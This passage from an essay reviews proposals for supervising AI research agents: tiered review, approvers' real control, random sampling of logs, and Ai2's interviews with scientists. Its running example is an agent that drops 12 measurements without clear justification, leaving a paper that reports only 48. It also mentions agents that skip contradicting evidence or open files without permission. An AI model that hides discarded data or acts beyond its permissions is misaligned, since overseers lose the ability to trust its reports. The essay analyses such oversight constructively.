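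A separate review offers less protection when an agent decides not to run an experiment, because the reviewer has no result to check. DeBardeleben partly addresses this by requiring an institutional owner for each rule that ranks proposals, and a record of how the rule changes. If a rule kept rejecting cheap, promising experiments, its owner would at least have a duty to explain why, but would need a sample of the rejected proposals to notice the pattern.

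### Approval without control

A critic could object that under all these arrangements a person signs a form and takes the blame if something goes wrong, while the agent makes the real decisions. King also warns that a nominal approver creates an illusion of accountability. He says approvers need enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene.

The mouse study shows how an approver could lack each of these:

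- Information: she receives a paper that describes only 48 measurements.
- Time: she receives a log of 2,000 decisions and has an hour to read it, which is less than two seconds for each.
- Authority: she questions the exclusions, but the project's manager can submit the paper anyway.
- Competence: she has never analysed raw data of this kind and can't tell a broken instrument from an unwelcome result.

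The last problem may grow, because junior scientists acquire such judgement through routine work that agents are taking over.

Adding a capable person doesn't guarantee better decisions either. King cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments, which found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. These losses were particularly common in decision-making tasks. The experiments didn't test the supervision of research agents, but they are indirect evidence against assuming that having a person sign off on a result makes it safer.

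The objection is therefore strong against a system that holds someone responsible without giving them a realistic chance to intervene, but it doesn't excuse the scientist in the example. She decided whether to publish, had the data and could have rerun the analysis in minutes. If her university had told her to approve 50 such papers a day, the university would bear more of the blame.

An institution could test whether its approvers have any control by planting a few unjustified exclusions in the drafts they receive. If the approvers accepted nearly all of these, their signatures would mean little, and it would be unfair to discipline an approver for missing an unjustified exclusion that wasn't planted.

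### Mo's three levels of review

An agent has no reputation to lose, and Mo adds that scientists can't punish it by excluding it from their community. Instead, she proposes automatic records of the agent's work and three levels of review: automated checks for everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full human review of high-stakes claims.

Work would also stop for human review at set points, such as when the agent moves from exploring ideas to testing one, uses a certain amount of computing time, or produces an unusual result. Agents with a good record in a field would get lighter supervision. A named person would be responsible for checking each contribution by an AI.

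In the mouse study, a simple automated check could compare the number of measurements collected with the number analysed and flag the difference. Random sampling is a good way to estimate how often an agent makes mistakes, but it would be much less reliable for finding a particular one. If the log recorded all 12 exclusions in a single entry, a reviewer who read 100 of the agent's 2,000 decisions would have a 5% chance of seeing it. If the log listed them separately, her chance of seeing at least one would be about 46% (1 − 0.95¹²).

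A full review would catch the problem only if someone considered the paper important enough to warrant one. Laboratories would therefore do well to require review of any exclusion that changes a conclusion, however minor the paper seems.

To support the need for a new system, Mo calculates that the gap between scientific output and people's ability to check it could grow 250-fold to 30,000-fold in five years. She extrapolates from the growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete. But an agent that can work on longer tasks doesn't necessarily produce proportionately more research, so the forecast is weak. There is much better support for the more modest claim that agents produce work faster than people can check it.

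Her argument about sanctions also leaves out the people who develop and use the agent. Developers can lose customers and scientists can lose their reputations, but only if others can trace a bad result to them. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier, so that researchers can see whether that agent is associated with a particular kind of error. This would give scientists a rough substitute for a colleague's reputation, although developers keep updating their systems, and one version's record may not apply to the next.

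Mo acknowledges that her proposals would take money and time that small research groups might struggle to find. Compulsory logging could also discourage scientists from exploring unfinished ideas. She suggests subsidies, gradual adoption and exemptions for exploratory work. Exempting agents' exploratory work would be a mistake, because much of what they wrongly discard is lost at that stage. A laboratory could keep records of this work private and still let an auditor sample them.

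### Whether science needs autonomous agents

In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) doubts that scientists should give agents this much independence. He argues that claims about lower costs often leave out paying people to oversee the systems and redo faulty work. He would have AI check people's work rather than have people check AI's. In the mouse study, the scientist would choose the exclusions and a program would warn her that the result depended on them.

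This would keep the decision with someone who can explain it. It would not suit work where people can't decide fast enough, such as screening thousands of compounds. Hosseini's opinion article also does not compare the errors made under the two arrangements, and people discard inconvenient data too, sometimes deliberately. His point about effort is stronger. An agent saves a scientist little work if she has to repeat most of its analysis before she can responsibly publish it.

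Scientists who might use agents seem more open to delegating work. In November 2026, Ai2 reported on interviews with 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences, recruited through a network from its earlier surveys. The interviewers asked where researchers would welcome help from agents, what could go wrong and what safeguards they would need.

Many respondents wanted help with time-consuming work, such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures. Several said they checked AI answers against the original publications. Some worried about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 grouped the conditions for trust under five headings: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Accountability included establishing who must verify AI-assisted findings and take responsibility for them.

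Some interviewees were excited that agents could speed up progress, while others feared for the role of human scientists. One early-career biologist deliberately limited their use of AI while learning skills to teach future students. Participants also called for training and enforced guidelines.

Based on the interviews, Ai2 proposes measures including tests of whether an agent overlooks contradictory evidence or opens files without permission. It would like scientists to help design these tests, but has not yet shown that the tests work.

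Seventeen interviews can reveal concerns that developers have missed, but can't show how common those concerns are among scientists. People who join a research network run by an AI institute may also be more interested in AI than their colleagues. Ai2 builds scientific agents itself, and its summary rarely gives the number of participants who held a view. The interviews record what scientists say they would check. The scientist in the example might have told an interviewer that she always looks at her data.
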